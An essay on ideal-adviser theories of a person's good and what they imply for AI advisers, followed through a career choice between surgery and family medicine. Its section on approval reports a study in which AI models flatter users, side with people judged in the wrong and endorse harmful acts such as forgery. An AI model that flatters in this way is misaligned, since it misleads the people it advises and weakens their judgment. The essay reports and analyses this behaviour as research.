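Perhaps a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything relevant. The simplest account is that whatever she wants is good for her, but people often want things by mistake. In a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin, when it contains petrol. Loeb (1995) observes that when people want something different after learning more, the change sometimes seems to be progress.

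Something can be good for a person to do even if a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to do it. The LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but if she were fully informed, she would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up. Philosophers call the mistake of overlooking such cases the *conditional fallacy*.

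Peter Railton designed a theory in 1986 to avoid the conditional fallacy, as the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains. According to Railton, Priya's good depends on what she would want if she had "complete and vivid knowledge" of herself and her surroundings and made no mistakes in working out how to get what she wants. Her good is what this informed self would want the actual Priya to want, given her actual situation. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind *ideal adviser* theories.

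Michael Smith makes a similar distinction between following an adviser's advice and following the adviser's example. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) retells his case of a squash player who is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried to do the same, she would lose control and hit her opponent. Her rational self would therefore advise her to leave the court and calm down.

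Smith is writing about what people have reason to do. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that a theory built on the rational self's example can easily deal with Smith's criticisms. In practice, though, the difference between what an adviser would do and what they would advise matters more as the adviser gets more capable. An expert skier might take the steepest slope down but tell a beginner to take the cable car.

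An adviser also has to decide which of a person's wants to accept and which to correct. Tubert suggests looking at whether one want depends on another. Someone who wants to catch the number 5 bus only to get to the beach should lose interest in the bus if it doesn't go there. But if she simply wants a day at the beach, an adviser should accept that. By this test, if Priya wants to be a surgeon because she thinks surgeons get to know their patients well, the system can tell her that they usually don't. If she just loves operating, it can recommend family medicine only by appealing to something else she wants, such as company.

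### Whether one self could judge every life

To compare surgery with family medicine, the informed Priya would have to know what each life is like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, the philosopher David Sobel (1994, not the economist who studied biased advisers) argues that this requirement makes the approach "unworkable". As crazy88 explains, Sobel starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias. A woman who had spent 30 years as a surgeon couldn't find out what it is like to be a family doctor who has never operated.

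The informed self might live each life in turn, forgetting the earlier ones, and get all her memories back at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the informed self could still misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad, or she might be so used to perfection that she thought the actual Priya would be better off dead. Priya also has more than one informed self, and the informed versions of her at 30 and at 60 might give different advice. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that these problems arise because the theories remove human limitations that help to shape how people value things.

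Rosati raises a similar problem about choosing one's own character. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own, and therefore no basis for preferring either life.

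Several replies drop the demand for a perfect comparison. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong review of this debate, points out that Sobel's argument needs a judge who never makes mistakes, which is more than we ask of anyone else. It describes a thesis in which Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream flavours. In another thesis, Anton Tupa argues that someone can know what a life is like, and judge it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. Norlin suggests that being fully informed could mean knowing as much as that person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this.

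The post by crazy88 instead considers simulating many versions of a person who have developed in different ways and letting them vote and bargain. No single version would then need to have all the experiences, but none could compare its own life with all the others, and the outcome might depend on which versions got a vote. Some errors would be tolerable because the post is about how an AI system could find out what is good for someone, whereas a definition of that person's good would have to be right in every case.

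These replies seem good enough for most advice. We can see that the man shouldn't drink the petrol without completely ranking the lives he could lead. Priya's choice is harder because either career would change what she cares about, and her informed selves might disagree about it however much they knew. In that case, perhaps neither career is better for her.

### When the adviser is someone else

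*Good advice and rational action* (2000) criticises Smith's theory because nobody can consult their ideal self, and in practice people can take advice only from others.

An outside adviser has an advantage over the ideal self because it can learn from thousands of people who have been surgeons or family doctors, instead of having to live both lives itself. But these people's tastes differ from Priya's, so their reports are only a rough guide to how she would find either life.

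Another of Rosati's objections is more serious for an outside adviser. She argues that someone may not care what her ideal self wants for her, because becoming fully informed may have changed that self too much to speak for her. Norlin compares this to telling a woman who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reports that Rosati isn't sure how much force this objection has. The ideal self might still have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want better information. An AI system was never Priya, so it seems that it could speak for her only by addressing such concerns.

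Shemmer also points out that even an ideal self needs goodwill. Suppose the informed Priya wants a life of leisure for herself and hard work for the actual Priya. We shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for the actual Priya, since her informed self may just want to see her suffer. We could add that the ideal self must be benevolent, but then the definition is circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone. This circularity doesn't matter to a patient looking for a kind doctor, because she can recognise kindness without defining it. But she needs evidence of that kindness, and competence alone doesn't provide it.

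Shemmer requires that the informed self be able to justify its advice, either to the person or to someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise, he thinks, it is an imposition rather than advice. He imagines a person getting a message supposedly from her informed self. If the message says not to drink from a glass, she can have the liquid tested. But if she has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and the message says to want vanilla, he thinks nothing could show that this is justified, because preferring vanilla doesn't serve any aim she already has.

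This seems too strict for an outside adviser. If a friend's food suggestions have usually turned out well, that is a reason to try the vanilla, and tasting a spoonful takes almost no effort. Priya can't try out ten years of family medicine as easily, but she could spend a month in a practice before deciding.

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) adapts the *Euthyphro* and asks whether something is good for a person because her ideal self would choose it, or whether her ideal self would choose it because it is good for her. David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes, compares the ideal self to a watch. We make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if the ideal self's wishes *make* things good, it is unclear why she needs to be well informed. Whichever is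 true of the ideal self, an outside adviser can be wrong about what is good for a person, just as an ordinary watch can be wrong about the time.

### Why approval is a weak test

Priya can judge advice fairly well in hindsight when its results are clear, as with how to treat a rash. Her later judgment is a poor test of career advice, because she would probably approve of whatever career she had chosen. If 90% of surgeons and 90% of family doctors are glad of their choice, we can't tell from her being glad which career would have been better for her.

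An adviser can also win approval without helping, by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when AI systems do it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common it is in 11 AI models and tested its effects on people in two experiments. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment.

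On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, which included forging a former supervisor's signature. These tests ended in August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

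For the first two experiments, the researchers chose four disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. People imagined being the poster and read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got agreeable replies and those who got critical ones.

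| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People rated the quality of the agreeable reply 9 to 15% higher than that of the critical one. In the first and third experiments, they also rated the system that gave it 6 to 8% higher for ability and 6 to 9% higher for integrity, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

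In the second experiment, people who thought the reply came from an AI system trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply affected their judgments just as much. The effect was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective, and many described even the sycophantic systems as "objective" or "fair".

The researchers left out a neutral reply because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. In the live chats, the critical version blamed people whatever they had done, and some of them may have been in the right. The researchers measured what people said just afterwards, not whether they later made up with anyone.

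The imagined disputes are the better evidence against using approval as a test, because we can compare people's approval with the forum's verdict. In those cases, people preferred the reply that contradicted the verdict and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models partly on such ratings, and so may be training them to flatter. A better test would be to ask people again months later, and also to ask the person on the other side of the dispute.

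### Whether good advice can weaken judgment

Even accurate advice can harm the person who gets it. If a tutor gives a pupil all the answers, the pupil gets the homework right, finishes early and is grateful, but learns nothing.

Aristotle thought that people develop *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to make good decisions about how to live, by making decisions. In 2022, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued that AI undermines this ability. A judge who follows sentencing guidelines and a manager whose software picks the candidates both use their own judgment less. With less practice, they may become worse at judging in other parts of their lives too. Eisikovits and Feldman also agree with Aristotle that using one's judgment is part of living well. That argument, like Hills's about moral understanding, would still apply if the software always made better decisions than people do.

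They consider an objection like Enoch's reply to Hills, that protecting people from bad decisions matters more than preserving the decision-maker's abilities. They answer that losing such a basic ability at least deserves serious public discussion. That is reasonable, but it gives the judge no guidance in the meantime.

It seems important who is harmed by the mistakes people make while practicing their judgment. If Priya chooses the wrong career, she bears most of the consequences and may learn from them. When a judge learns by getting a sentence wrong, the defendant is harmed. Suppose a judge hears 500 cases a year and would get 20% of the sentences wrong, while a system would get 5% wrong. If she decided one case in ten without the system to stay in practice, seven or eight more people a year would get the wrong sentence. She could avoid this by recording her own sentence and then imposing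 the system's, like the radiologist with her scans. Eisikovits and Feldman might reply that someone whose decisions never count isn't really exercising judgment.

### Whether heeding an adviser settles a disagreement

Two other philosophers have proposed a compromise between this concern and Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference. Their *principle of epistemic heed* tells people to exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence's opinion whenever possible. To heed an opinion is to pay careful attention to it, which doesn't require adopting it. In practice, a person would:

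1. work out her own answer;
2. get the system's opinion and try to understand the reasoning and data behind it;
3. compare the two;
4. decide in the light of both, leaning towards the system when it is clearly superior.

One objection is that this wastes effort, because attending carefully to a correct answer doesn't make it more correct. The principle's defenders reply that people still walk when they could drive, because walking is good for them.

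The principle is less clear about what someone should do when she disagrees with the system. Suppose Priya has followed the first three steps and understands why the system recommends family medicine, but still thinks she should be a surgeon.

The two philosophers have in mind a superintelligence that makes no errors and shares human values. If Priya knew she had such an adviser, she would know she was wrong whenever they disagreed. Heeding its advice would then mean thinking for herself as practice and then doing what it says. But the adviser would also know how much it matters to her to make this choice herself, so it might decline to recommend a career at all.

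If the system can make mistakes, Priya has to know how much weight to give its opinion, and the principle doesn't specify this. She could take both views into account and still choose either career. The instruction to lean towards the system when it is clearly superior doesn't help much either, because it may be clearly better at predicting her income and hours but not at judging which life would suit her.

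The principle's defenders accept that their steps aren't a fixed procedure, and compare heeding to a skill. They suggest that people can learn from their disagreements with the system by working out where their own reasoning went wrong, which assumes that the system was right. To learn when to trust it and when to trust herself, Priya needs some other way to find out who was right, but she will never see how the career she didn't choose would have gone. She could start with smaller decisions that soon show results, such as how to revise for an exam.
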